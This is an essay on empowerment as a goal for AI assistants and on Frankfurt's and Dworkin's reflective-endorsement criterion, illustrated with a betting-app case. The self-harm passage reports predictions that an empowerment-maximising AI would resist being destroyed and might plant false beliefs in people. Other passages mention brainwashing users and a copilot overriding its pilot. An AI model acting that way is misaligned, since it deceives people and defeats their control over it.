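# Reflective endorsement as a criterion for AI that empowers people, and where it fails

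## Empowerment as a goal for AI assistants, and why counting options is not enough

In AI research, empowerment means increasing what a person can bring about, whatever she wants. Several groups of researchers have proposed it as the aim of an AI assistant. The idea is attractive because the assistant widens its user's options and leaves her to decide what to do with them. But people have desires they would rather not have, and a person with more power can act on those as well. One proposed remedy is reflective endorsement, the approval someone gives to a desire after thinking it over. On this view, which draws on the philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, an assistant truly empowers a person only if it extends her ability to act on desires she endorses.

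The main alternative to making empowerment the goal is to build an assistant that works out what its user wants and helps her get it. In an assistance game, a framework that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, the machine starts out uncertain about the person's utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) and learns it by interacting with her. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that this approach needs a true utility function to exist and to be recoverable from behaviour. They doubt designers can rely on either, because people's goals change, different goals can explain the same behaviour, and predictions about them stay uncertain.

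Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) describe a more everyday problem in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. A coding assistant guesses which function a programmer has in mind, writes a long block of code based on that guess, and leaves her to fix whatever it got wrong. It could ask her first, but every question interrupts her work. An assistant that widened her options without guessing would avoid both the repairs and the interruptions, but this requires defining exactly what it means to widen a person's options.

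### Empowerment as channel capacity

Most technical work on the subject goes back to a definition that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv published in 2005. They borrowed a quantity from communication engineering, the capacity of a channel, which is the largest amount of information that a line can carry from sender to receiver. Here the sender is an agent choosing its next few actions, and the receiver is the state of the world afterwards. In the form that Ellis and colleagues use:

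E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the present state, A is a sequence of n actions, and S′ is the state n steps later. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about S′. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions over the possible action sequences, so the formula measures how much influence the agent could have, regardless of how it usually acts. Someone facing four buttons that each light a different lamp has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If every button lights the same lamp, or each one lights a lamp at random, that person has none. To make empowerment a goal for an assistant, designers use the user's actions in the formula instead of the assistant's.

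Defining empowerment as channel capacity appeals because it doesn't refer to what people want. Heitzig and Potham also see this as a weakness, because power ordinarily means power to attain something, and a flow of information from actions to states is hard to interpret that way. They add that channel capacity suits a perfectly rational chooser and doesn't account for people who press the wrong button or lose track of a long list.

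### A measure built on possible goals

Their replacement starts from a list of goals that a person might conceivably have. A goal is a set of states of the world that would count as success, such as all the states in which she is at her sister's house. For each goal the AI estimates C, the probability that she would attain it if she had it, with a discount for every step of delay. A goal already attained gets 1 and an unreachable one gets 0. Her power is then

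I = log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + … + Cₙ^ζ), with ζ greater than 1.

Summing over goals makes her power grow with each additional goal she can attain. The exponent ζ (zeta) makes goals she can attain reliably count for more. Heitzig and Potham (2025) illustrate this with coin tosses in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier version of the proposal. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes contributes 1 + 1 = 2 to the sum. A person who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results, contributes four terms of (½)^ζ, which total less than 2 for any ζ above 1. With ζ = 2 the total is exactly 1, which is zero bits. The logarithm converts the sum into bits and makes a person's power in two unconnected parts of her life add up. Someone who can attain k goals for certain has log₂ k bits, which equals the channel capacity in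 that simple case.

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms. They require, for instance, that slowing down every goal equally never change which of two situations gives a person more power, and this leads to a power law in C. The axioms require only that ζ be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham argue for ζ = 2 from symmetry. If k outcomes each occur with probability 1/k whatever the person does, she has no power over which one occurs. With ζ = 2 the measure then gives −log₂ k, the negative of the log₂ k she scores when she can bring about any of the k outcomes with certainty.

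Another axiom, neutrality, requires that a person's power depend only on how many goals they could attain at each level of probability, not on what those goals are.

The calculation doesn't require a belief about what she actually wants. The AI needs a model of how the world responds to actions and a model of how people behave given a goal, such as what she would do if she wanted to be at her sister's. An assistant of this kind cannot go wrong by mistaking her goal, and its designers need no data about her in particular to draw up the list. Heitzig and Potham explore the hypothesis that such complete ignorance of people's goals might be enough for an AI to be both safe and useful.

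The AI's overall objective combines the individual measure across many people, giving extra weight to those with the least power, and then across time and uncertain futures. The AI maximises this total only "softly", choosing higher-scoring actions more often but not always the highest-scoring one, because Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some important aspects of power. So far they have supported the approach only with proofs and toy models, leaving trials with people to later work.

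### The betting example

A woman at home on a free evening with some money in her account can cook for friends, see a film, visit her sister or save the money, and she is certain to succeed at whichever she chooses. Each C is 1, the sum is 4, and her power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If she then gets a betting app on her phone, placing a bet is a fifth thing she can do for certain, so her power rises to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits.

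Suppose she has bet before, dislikes that she does it, and asks her assistant to block the app. If the assistant complies, her power drops from 2.32 bits to 2. By this measure, the assistant has made her worse off by the same amount as if it had stopped her from visiting her sister.

The size of the loss also depends on how the goals are listed. If the list includes bets on twelve different matches, the app raises her possible outcomes from four to sixteen and doubles her power to 4 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge the general problem that some goals come in many more variants than others, which can distort the measure or let someone manipulate it. They suggest dropping the separate list and treating every state of the world as a possible goal. That removes one arbitrary decision, but the result still depends on how finely the AI's model divides up the world.

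An assistant built this way need not refuse her. "The app is blocked" is a state of the world that she might want, and Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to follow instructions because being able to direct it makes people more capable. They also expect it to check before doing anything irreversible, in case the instruction was a mistake. In their worked case, with a person who errs one time in ten and discounts each step of delay by one per cent, the AI asks for confirmation once and then obeys. Other things equal, it would favour a block that she can lift whenever she likes, since that keeps the most options open. Such a block does little for someone who wants protection from what she will want at eleven at night, and the conflict between what she wants now and what she will want then needs separate treatment.

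### Mistakes, long menus and harm

The simple count assumes that the woman always does what she sets out to do. The full measure drops that assumption and gives more sensible results.

In one of Heitzig and Potham's models, a person chooses imperfectly among k options and picks the one she wants with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where β measures how accurately she chooses. Each added option gives her one more possible goal but makes every other goal slightly harder to reach. Her power peaks at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, which is roughly six for β = 2 and ζ = 2. Six options give her 1.09 bits of power, while twenty give only 0.65, because with twenty she picks the one she wants barely more than a quarter of the time. An assistant that maximised channel capacity would give her as many options as it could. Heitzig and Potham's would stop at a number she can handle, which is a real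 improvement, but their measure doesn't help decide which option to leave out. If five options are too many for her, removing the film increases her measured power exactly as much as removing the bet.

Accounting for habit does more to bring the measure into line with her view. Heitzig and Potham describe a model of behaviour in which people sometimes act on goals and sometimes fall back on routine. They do not apply it to gambling, but it can be extended to her case. Suppose that whenever the app is available and she sets out to do one of her other four activities, she drifts into betting with probability p. Those four goals now have C = 1 − p, and with ζ = 2 the sum is 4(1 − p)² + 1. Blocking the app would restore her to 2 bits. If she drifts one evening in ten, the sum with the app available is 4.24, or 2.08 bits, so blocking still counts as a loss. If she drifts one evening in five, the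 sum is 3.56, or 1.83 bits, so blocking counts as a gain. The change from loss to gain happens when p is a little over 13 per cent.

Later losses can also lead the AI to block the app, because the long-term objective counts the power she will have tomorrow as well as tonight. For a single person, with the parameters for aversion to inequality and uncertainty all set to 1, the AI minimizes the sum of 1/N, where N is her effective number of options in each period. Suppose two evenings are separate periods with almost equal weight. With the app blocked, the sum is ¼ + ¼ = 0.5. With it open, the sum is 0.4 if she keeps all her options, but there is a chance q that she bets tonight and loses so much that she can afford only two outcomes tomorrow. This makes the expected sum 0.4 + 0.3q, so blocking is better once q exceeds one third.

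Heitzig and Potham reason the same way about means of self-harm, though here they offer only a conjecture, not a formal analysis. Giving someone the means to hurt herself raises her power at first but may destroy it later, so the AI would provide them only if it thought she most probably wouldn't hurt herself with them. It would be even more reluctant to give her the means to harm others. Some of their other predictions are less comfortable. The AI would usually let people pause it but would tend to prevent them from destroying it, because losing it permanently would leave them less capable. It might also give people false beliefs about one another's behaviour when accurate ones would lead them to coordinate badly.

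The measure can therefore favour blocking the app, and on some assumptions it should. The result depends on how often she drifts into betting and how much the betting reduces her future options, but not on her opinion of her own gambling. Two women might each drift into a bet one evening in ten. One hates it and has asked for the block, while the other regards an unplanned bet as part of a pleasant evening. The measure gives both the same figure and counts the block as a loss for both. At one evening in five, it counts the block as a gain for both, including the woman who never asked for it and would resent it.

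This follows from neutrality, because a measure that treats all goals alike cannot distinguish a desire its owner accepts from one she wishes she did not have. A richer model of the world could include her state of mind, so that "she no longer wants to bet" became a possible goal, but that would only add another term to the sum and leave the term for betting unchanged. Weighting goals by how likely she is to have them would not be enough either, because a woman who bets most evenings very probably wants to bet, even if she wishes she did not. Heitzig and Potham mention this weighting as a middle course between pure empowerment and assistance games.

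### A trial with programmers

Ellis and colleagues have tested a form of empowerment on people, with encouraging results in the setting they chose. Their assistant, Empower, suggests code as a programmer types. Its training assumes that programmers influence how a program turns out mainly at points of real choice, and very little when writing boilerplate, since anyone could predict their next keystrokes. The assistant should therefore write the predictable stretch and stop where the choice begins. To train it, they cut off existing programs at random points and used a language model to measure how predictable each continuation was. They then trained the assistant on the longest continuation that stayed above a set level of likelihood. The method doesn't require user ratings or a guess about what users are building.

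In a double-blind comparison, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant was Empower, and the other was the same underlying model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without the special training and with each suggestion capped at 20 tokens (word fragments). Fourteen of the 18 (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more in practice (p = 0.015). That p-value matches a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.03. 61% said Empower made more relevant suggestions, but chance could easily produce that difference (p = 0.240).

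Users seem to have liked getting fewer and shorter suggestions. The logs show that Empower made about 208 per user, against 333 for the comparison assistant, and that they were roughly half as long. Users accepted 8.08% of Empower's suggestions, against 6.18%, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The sample is small, and all the tasks were competition problems, as Ellis and colleagues point out. The training also uses predictability as a rough proxy for empowerment. The study is therefore good evidence that programmers like an assistant that stops its suggestions at the right point, but only indirect evidence about empowerment itself.

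Unwanted desires also seldom cause trouble in programming. A programmer's options are the different programs she might write next. She may write a bad one, but she is unlikely to be fighting an urge to write it, and the options she ignores don't tempt her. In the betting case, just having the option changes what the person does. This difference matters for the wider uses that Ellis and colleagues have in mind, which include assistants that notice when a person would predictably take some action and take it for her. Such an assistant would close a bracket in a code editor, but it would also open a betting app for a woman who predictably opens one at ten o'clock.

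### Whether empowerment is nearly enough

The blogger Jacob Cannell makes the most ambitious case for empowerment in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), where he argues that a safe AI does not need a detailed and accurate model of human values. His premise is instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any long-term goal calls for the same means, such as survival, knowledge, health, wealth and allies. People who disagree about what to do with their lives still want these. Cannell argues that the longer the planning horizon, the more closely the best plan for gaining power matches the best plan for fulfilling a person's values, whatever those values are. He adds that values change over time, so an AI that learned today's values in detail might lock in mistakes or passing fashions, while empowerment would remain useful to people whatever they later became.

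In a reply below the post, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes wrote that people start doing things out of curiosity or for fun long before they could know that such behaviour tends to increase their power. He argued that people want to have fun and not to suffer ["as an end in itself"](#), so an AI devoted to empowering them would pursue different goals for them than they have for themselves.

He used money to illustrate the consequence. The goal of such an AI would be for her to accumulate resources without spending them, and for her to want to do so.

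Part of this dispute is about psychology, because Cannell's post derives curiosity, social status and even fun from a general drive towards empowerment. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), Byrnes answers that evolution gave people a collection of separate drives that only approximate such a drive. A person's quick temper may protect her position by teaching others not to cross her, but that is not why she gets angry. In the comments Cannell had mostly agreed that evolution built in such wants because they tend to lead to empowerment. In responses printed within Byrnes's post he goes further, claiming that infants learn through a powerful general mechanism for seeking empowerment and that they pick up the drive for status early in life instead of being born with it. The designers of an assistant need not settle the question. Even if fun exists because it once made our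 ancestors more capable, a person who wants an enjoyable evening wants it for its own sake.

Cannell concedes that an AI that optimised purely for a person's empowerment would always prefer their long-term power to a short-term pleasure such as a $100 meal. Empowerment covers only the long-term part of what people value, which is why his title includes the word "almost", and he would use learned human values for the rest. He thinks the short-term part is much easier to model. Perhaps it is, but the AI would still have to guess what people want, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

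Byrnes also asked how the formula could distinguish an AI that spends Monday gathering resources to give a person on Tuesday from one that spends Monday brainwashing her to want more power, so that she then gathers more resources for herself. Cannell answers that an AI more capable than people would do better to make the wealth itself. But then she is protected from brainwashing only if it is the less efficient method, and Cannell concedes in his post that "using some clever words" to steer people towards greater empowerment would be an easy gain.

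Another commenter raised a problem closer to the betting app, which is that people sometimes want to give up options. A tourist seals herself into a submarine, and a protester lets others tie her to a tree. The commenter cited *Assistance via Empowerment*, a 2020 experiment in which a software copilot helped people land a simulated spacecraft. When the designers gave too much weight to the pilot's empowerment, the copilot overrode her and hovered, because a craft in the air can reach more places than one on the ground. Cannell attributed this to the game's short horizon. He argued that when fuel is limited and the pilot has years of life after the mission, landing safely is also the most empowering plan. He is probably right about the spacecraft, but the protester is harder to account for this way, because giving up her freedom of movement is the point of her protest.

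Counting options over a long horizon would help the woman who wants her betting app blocked, since gambling drains the money that most of her later options depend on. But it would also count against dinner with her friends, because dinner costs money too. Over a short horizon, the bet and the dinner both count as options worth having, so neither horizon distinguishes them. She wants both, but wishes she did not want to bet. An assistant needs some way of taking this desire about a desire into account before it can tell which of the two to help her with.

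## Frankfurt, Dworkin and the endorsement criterion

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, published by Harry Frankfurt in 1971, gave philosophers a vocabulary for desires about desires. Gerald Dworkin developed a similar idea through the 1970s and 1980s as an account of autonomy, or self-government. The endorsement criterion requires different things of an assistant depending on which philosopher it follows, because Dworkin added a condition that Frankfurt did not have and later gave up part of his own view.

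### Desires, the will and second-order volitions

Frankfurt locates the difference between persons and other creatures "in the structure of a person's will" (quoted in course notes from Pomona College). He rejects the common view that reason is the difference, because some other animals also make choices and a few seem to deliberate.

For Frankfurt, a first-order desire is a desire to do or have something. On a free evening, the woman with the betting app may want to bet, to cook for her friends and to get an early night. Frankfurt reserves the word "will" for the desire that moves her all the way to action. If she opens the app at eleven, her will is to bet, however much she also wanted to be asleep. This differs from everyday speech, where giving in to an urge shows a lack of will.

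A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain first-order desire. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he could help them more if he knew what their craving felt like. He wants to want the drug, but he has no wish to take it. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves a person to act. The doctor has no second-order volition in favour of the drug, because he doesn't want the desire for it to move him to act. The woman has a second-order volition about her evenings, because she wants some desire other than the urge to bet to guide what she does. Frankfurt holds that second-order volitions, not second-order desires in general, are essential to being a person.

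A second-order volition against an urge need not be a wish to be rid of it. The philosopher P. S. Greenspan, writing about her own years as a smoker, says she minded smoking because of its ill effects and would have been satisfied to stop and go on wanting to smoke. On her reading of Frankfurt, she would then have had free will about smoking even while the craving continued. So if the woman's blocker keeps her urge from turning into bets, it does what she wants, and the assistant doesn't need to try to change what she feels at eleven at night.

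### Freedom of action and freedom of the will

Frankfurt uses these terms to define two kinds of freedom. Freedom of action is roughly the freedom to do what one wants, and freedom of the will is the freedom to have the will one wants. Sider's course handout *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* quotes a passage in which Frankfurt finds it "both natural and useful" to treat the two as analogous. Either can exist without the other. A prisoner has lost most of her freedom of action, but she may be glad to have all the desires that move her. The woman with the app can do whatever she likes with her evening but still cannot get the will she wants.

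Option measures come close to measuring freedom of action, so they could not distinguish between the two women who drift into betting equally often. The women have the same freedom of action but regard the desire that moves them differently.

Stump (1988), in *Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will*, sets out Frankfurt's account of free will as three conditions:

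- The person has second-order volitions.
- Her will does not clash with them.
- She has the will she has because of them, so that if they had been different, her will would have been different too.

The last condition excludes agreement that comes about by chance. If the betting company's servers fail one evening and the woman, with nothing to bet on, cooks for her friends, she has done what she wanted herself to do, but only by luck. Frankfurt says that someone in this position feels the lack of a free will. If the app is instead closed because she asked her assistant to block it, her second-order volition has caused the result indirectly, which Stump's version of the condition allows.

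Stump also distinguishes obstacles outside a person from obstacles within. In one of her examples, a man stays in a room because scientists have put a device in his brain that makes him want to stay. In another, a superstitious teacher wants to leave for his class, but a black cat is asleep above the door. He struggles with his fear, gives in to it, and stays. Both men act on a desire to stay, and neither has the will he wants. An assistant that only opened doors would not help the teacher, who needs help overcoming his fear.

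### Three addicts

Frankfurt's best-known cases are addicts who are physically dependent on the same drug and will all take it, but who differ in what they think of their desire for it.

The unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain. He wants the desire to refrain to determine what he does, but he always takes the drug. Frankfurt thinks such a man can meaningfully say that he is moved by "a force other than his own" and that he takes the drug against his will.

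The wanton has no second-order volitions. He may want the drug and also want to keep his job, but he has no preference about which desire he acts on. Frankfurt classes all nonhuman animals and young children as wantons, along with some adults. A wanton can still be clever about getting what he wants. Greenspan gives her cat as an example. He sometimes comes when she calls, depending on whether he would like some petting or suspects that she means to clip his claws. He decides for reasons of a sort, but he has no opinion about which of those reasons ought to move him.

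Greenspan adds that a person can be a wanton about only one subject. A smoker, for example, might reflect on the rest of her life but never on smoking. This case matters more for assistants because, although few users are wantons about everything, most people have never considered whether they approve of wanting most of the things they ask for.

The willing addict is delighted with his addiction, so his desires agree at both levels. As Greenspan points out, Frankfurt denies that this gives him free will, though readers often assume it does. The man would take the drug whatever he thought about it, so his approval does not control his will. Frankfurt does say that he takes the drug freely and "of his own free will", since the desire that moves him is one he wants to be moved by. Frankfurt is distinguishing acting of one's own free will, which requires only that one's desires agree, from having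 a free will, which also requires control.

An endorsement criterion could require only that a person agree with his desire, or also that he be able to control whether he acts on it. If agreement is enough, an assistant serves the willing addict by fetching the drug. If control matters too, it might serve him better by offering a treatment that would let him choose whether to take the drug, though he has no interest in treatment. The criterion usually refers to desires a person endorses, so it requires only agreement, and the willing addict does endorse his desire for the drug.

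One of the recurrent criticisms of Frankfurt that Stump lists is that someone else might have implanted the higher-order volition. If a manipulator made a man approve of his craving, the man's desires would agree perfectly, yet he seems as much of a puppet as a man with an implanted craving. Dworkin's additional condition deals with this case.

### Dworkin's early formula

In *Autonomy and Behavior Control* (1976), Dworkin analysed autonomy as authenticity plus procedural independence. Authenticity, which is close to Frankfurt's agreement between levels, means that a person identifies with the desires that move her and regards them as hers. Procedural independence concerns how she came to identify with them, and she lacks it if manipulation, deception, hypnotic suggestion or something similar produced that identification.

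A person can be autonomous in this sense while letting others make decisions for her. Dworkin distinguished procedural independence, which she lacks if she was tricked or pressured into her choice, from substantive independence, which she gives up when she lets others decide for her. A nun who vows obedience gives up much of her substantive independence, but on his view she remains autonomous if nobody tricked or pressured her into the vow and she stands by it. By the same reasoning, a user can hand her diary, shopping and investments to an assistant without losing any autonomy, provided that she wants this arrangement and wasn't tricked or pressured into wanting it.

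*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) uses this difference to classify theories of autonomy. Structural theories, such as Frankfurt's, concern how a person's desires relate to one another, while procedural theories, such as Dworkin's, concern the process behind those desires. Under a structural theory, an assistant could in principle find out whether a desire was the user's own by asking her good enough questions today. Under a procedural theory, it would also need to know some of her history, including its own past dealings with her.

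The condition can be hard to apply. Brainwashing clearly violates it, and *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, a survey of theories of autonomy, explains the violation as interference with a person's ability to evaluate her desires and choices critically. But a good teacher also changes what a student approves of. Dworkin accepted that the condition depends on telling influences that subvert a person's reflection from those that improve it. He gave examples of both but no general test. The examples leave unclear which kind of influence an assistant has when it chooses which facts to mention and in what order.

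### Why Dworkin changed his mind

By the time of *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Dworkin no longer thought that identifying with one's desires made a person autonomous. He now took autonomy to be the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences and values. He gave three reasons for the change.

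One problem with the early formula was that a person could gain and lose her autonomy from day to day. She might identify with a desire on Monday, find it alien on Tuesday and identify with it again on Wednesday. Dworkin thought that autonomy describes how someone leads her life over a long stretch and cannot come and go like this.

He also thought the formula misdescribed what is wrong with interference. Someone who manipulates a person or keeps her ignorant may leave all her present identifications unchanged, but the interference damages her ability to make or reject them.

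Dworkin's third reason matters most for assistants. Suppose a woman is envious and dislikes this about herself. She can bring her desires into agreement either by no longer envying people or by no longer minding that she does. The early formula counts both as gains in autonomy, which he found hard to believe. Procedural independence doesn't solve the problem, since it only rules out bad methods of getting her to stop minding.

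The betting case has the same structure. An assistant that aims at agreement can help the woman stop betting or help her accept it. It might point out, truthfully, that she can afford her losses, that many people bet, and that the guilt spoils evenings she would otherwise enjoy. If this persuades her, her desires agree, and persuading her may be much less work than getting her to stop. Under the 1988 view, the assistant has no reason to prefer persuasion, because it leaves her no more able to examine her betting and change it than she was before.

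The early formula has the advantage that an assistant can apply it to a single request, by asking whether the woman endorses wanting this and whether she came to endorse it in an acceptable way. The 1988 capacity view gives no answer when she asks at eleven for the block to come off, because her capacity for reflection will be much the same tomorrow whether the assistant agrees or refuses. That view is more useful over months, when it favours an assistant that keeps her informed, leaves her real decisions to make and doesn't do all her thinking for her, since people may lose an ability they never use.

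An account of autonomy can include both endorsement and the capacity for critical reflection. *Autonomy, ethical*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes a definition of autonomy as the capacity to assess one's basic desires and values, revise them when there is reason to, and act on those one endorses after critical reflection. An assistant built on this definition would use endorsement to decide what to help with, and it would also have to avoid weakening the person's capacity. The endorsement criterion doesn't include that second requirement.

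### The argument for the criterion

The case for the criterion runs as follows.

1. Empowerment serves a person when, and only when, it extends her ability to do what is her own.
2. Desires that she disowns are not her own in this sense.
3. Her endorsement marks which desires are her own.
4. So an assistant should extend her abilities in line with what she endorses.

All her desires, including the urge to bet, are her own in the sense that they occur in her mind. The argument depends on a narrower sense, in which the unwilling addict can call his craving foreign to him. The argument also leaves out other people. If a man wholeheartedly endorses his wish to poison a rival, the argument shows at most that helping him would serve him. The conclusion therefore holds only when nothing else counts against helping.

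Premise 2 covers desires a person disowns and premise 3 covers desires she endorses, but she has neither disowned nor endorsed many of her desires. Someone who asks for directions to a café has seldom asked herself whether she approves of wanting coffee. If the assistant may help only with desires she has endorsed, it will have to question her about nearly everything, and empowerment was supposed to avoid such interruptions. If it may help with any desire she hasn't disowned, it won't need to question her, but it will also do whatever a wanton asks. The second rule is surely right for coffee, but for loans, surgery or a new betting account, the assistant could reasonably look for some sign that she approves of her desire.

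A person may also have conflicting second-order desires. In an example Stump takes from Dostoyevsky's *The Possessed*, a man might want to have the desire to gamble because it would make his friends like him, and also want not to have it because that would impress a woman he admires. Whichever desire moves him, one of his second-order desires opposes it. Stump concludes that his will is not free whether he gambles or refrains. Endorsement doesn't mark either desire as his own, so an assistant that relied on it would have no basis for choosing between them until he made up his mind.

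One objection to Premise 1 is that a person may endorse bad aims, and that power to pursue them does her no good. *Autonomy and Orthonomy* makes a version of this objection, arguing that an account of self-government without robust normative conditions promotes a mistaken ideal. It holds that governing oneself always depends on a capacity to govern well. Someone who accepts this will want an assistant to consider whether her aims are good, as well as whether she endorses them.

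Conflicts between a person's present and reflective selves cast doubt on premise 2. An exercise in the Pomona College notes has students think of someone who wishes he did not have certain desires but would be freer if he acted on them. One plausible example is a man whose church taught him to be ashamed of wanting other men. He disowns the desire, but it may be more truly his than the shame is.

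Premise 3 faces the most objections. Endorsement is itself a kind of desire, so it needs some source of authority over the desires it is used to judge. If that authority must come from a still higher desire, there is no obvious place to stop. The assistant can also cause the endorsements that others use to judge it. And if "endorses" means "would endorse under ideal conditions", somebody has to choose those conditions.

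Even if all three premises are true, the assistant still has to find out what the woman with the app endorses. In *Autonomy, second-order states, and critical reflection*, Wakeman doubts that behaviour can settle this, because the same behaviour fits competing descriptions of what someone wants. Wakeman also doubts that asking can settle it, since psychological research indicates that people do not have introspective access to their own mental processes. The woman's betting record looks the same whether she hates the habit or enjoys it, and what she says about it may be a poor guide to what moves her. Evidence about what users approve of, say they want and later regret bears on whether an assistant can find out what they endorse.

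### Actual, retrospective and hypothetical endorsement

The argument also leaves open when a person must give her endorsement, and whether she must give it at all.

Actual endorsement is what she approves of now. It is the easiest kind to learn about, since the assistant can ask her, but also the least stable, because her answer may change between morning and night.

Retrospective endorsement is what a person approves of afterwards. Regret seems to be good evidence that something went wrong, but it comes too late to guide the decision, so an assistant can use only a forecast of it. Regret also depends on luck. A woman who bets fifty pounds may be pleased the next day that nothing stopped her if she won five hundred, but she will wish that something had if she lost. Her reasons for betting and her attitude to gambling may have been the same in both cases.

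Hypothetical endorsement is what a person would approve of under stated conditions, for instance if she were calm and sober and knew the odds. It is the only kind of endorsement that applies to someone who has never thought about the matter. It also allows the assistant to overrule everything she has ever said by claiming that she would have said something else under those conditions.

Greenspan describes two episodes from her smoking days that show how actual and hypothetical endorsement can differ. In one, she has resolved to stop, but the paper she is writing goes badly and she gives in to the urge to smoke. In the other, after this has happened several times, she decides before starting a paper that she needs to smoke while she writes. She actually endorses her smoking only in the second episode. But she suspects that such a plan can involve self-delusion, in which the planner shuts out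 drawbacks that outweigh the benefits. If hers did, she would not endorse it with the drawbacks clearly in view, and the planned smoking may have no more hypothetical endorsement than the unplanned smoking.

### Five cases compared

The differences are easiest to see in cases that are otherwise the same. Suppose four addicts each ask an assistant for the drug. One is unwilling, one is willing and one is a wanton. A hypnotist has secretly given the fourth both his craving and his contentment with it. Each has four other ways to spend the evening, but if the drug is within reach he takes it, whatever else he set out to do, and it uses up the evening.

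Each option measure gives the same result for all four men. Channel capacity counts the drug as a fifth option, as it did the betting app, so by that measure the assistant should supply it to all four. If Heitzig and Potham's measure allows for the compulsion, the assistant should refuse all four, because with the drug within reach the only goal each man can attain is taking it, and his power falls to zero bits.

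The fifth case is Ulysses. He wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast, plug their ears with wax and ignore any later order to release him. When the song begins, he demands that they untie him. In his 1988 book, Dworkin holds that Ulysses regards the pull of the song as alien to him, so the crew help him shape his own life by limiting his liberty as he asked.

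The table shows whether each standard would have the assistant (or, in the last case, the crew) do what the man is asking for now.

| Case | Option measure | Actual endorsement | Retrospective endorsement | Hypothetical endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling addict | Yes by channel capacity; no if the measure allows for compulsion | No | No, unless he later comes to accept the habit | No, under most conditions |
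| Willing addict | Same as for the unwilling addict | Yes | Yes, if he stays content | Depends on the conditions, such as whether he knows what the drug will do to him |
| Wanton | Same as for the unwilling addict | No answer, since he has no view of his desire | No answer, unless he later begins to reflect | An answer only if the conditions turn him into someone who reflects |
| Contented addict with engineered desires | Same as for the unwilling addict | Yes; no if Dworkin's procedural independence applies | Yes, for as long as the hypnosis lasts | Depends on whether the conditions undo the hypnosis |
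| Ulysses at the mast | Yes over the next few minutes; no over the coming years | No if he still regards the pull of the song as alien; yes if the song has won over his judgement too | No | No, if the conditions leave out the song |

The criterion works best in the case of the unwilling addict, where the three kinds of endorsement normally match. It also distinguishes him from the willing addict, which no option measure does.

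The endorsement criterion can't be applied directly to a wanton, because he doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. One could imagine what he would approve of if he reflected, but a man who cared about his own will would be so different that his approval seems to belong to someone else. Adults who look after small children have a similar problem, and they go by what is good for the child. An assistant dealing with a wanton would need a standard like that, or a measure of the options open to him. If someone is a wanton only about her smoking, the assistant could ask what she thinks of the habit. She might then form a view for the first time, and the assistant's wording could affect which view she forms.

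The hypnotised man is harder to deal with because he gives the assistant no sign that anything is wrong. If it asks whether he approves of his craving, he says yes, both now and a year later. His answers are the same as the willing addict's, and only his history differs. Procedural independence distinguishes the two cases, but only if the assistant learns about the hypnotist. Hypothetical endorsement may also distinguish them, but only if its conditions include knowing about the hypnosis or being free of it, and whoever adds that condition has already decided that the history matters.

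The case of Ulysses exposes an ambiguity in actual endorsement. When he shouts from the mast to be released, he expresses a first-order desire. Whether he also endorses that desire depends on how the song affects him. If it only makes him long to go, he may still disapprove of the longing as he struggles. If it makes him think that going is right, he now endorses the desire, and only his earlier instructions or his later gratitude supports the crew's refusal to release him.

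### The idea in developers' documents

Two leading AI companies now use reflective endorsement in the documents that describe how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) announced a long statement, used in training, of the values and conduct the company wants from its model Claude. That statement, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, applies the idea to dependence on the model. It says that Claude should not encourage people to rely on it when this is not in their genuine interest, and that acceptable forms of reliance "are those that a person would endorse on reflection".

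Anthropic illustrates this with someone who asks for a piece of code. Depending on Claude for it is fine if she doesn't want to learn how to write it herself, but may not be if she has said that she wants to improve her own abilities. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic suggests that Claude provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

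The word "would" makes the endorsement hypothetical, and Anthropic doesn't specify the conditions beyond "on reflection". Those conditions matter little in the coding example, because what the user has said about wanting to learn settles the question. They matter more for someone who talks to Claude every night and says she is happy with this, but might think differently after a month of seeing friends. Anthropic also allows Claude to act on a reasonable inference that dependence is not in a person's interest. This is a standard of welfare, and it can conflict with endorsement, as when the willing addict endorses a habit that may be bad for him.

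The test covers reliance, not helpfulness in general. For helpfulness more broadly, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh a person's immediate desires, deeper goals, unstated standards, autonomy and long-term wellbeing. If she chooses something legal but very dangerous, Claude may express concern but should respect that the decision is hers. The constitution also contains something close to procedural independence. Anthropic defines manipulation as influence on beliefs or actions by "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency", and it wants Claude to rely on evidence, demonstrations, sound argument, and accurate and relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest. Like Dworkin's condition, this definition depends on knowing which means are legitimate. Anthropic gives examples of means it rules out, such as techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses.

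OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. An earlier version already used language close to that of empowerment. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explained that models should "empower users to make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda. The version of 29 October 2026 covers reflection in more depth. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents this version as a reorganisation around underlying values, including human agency.

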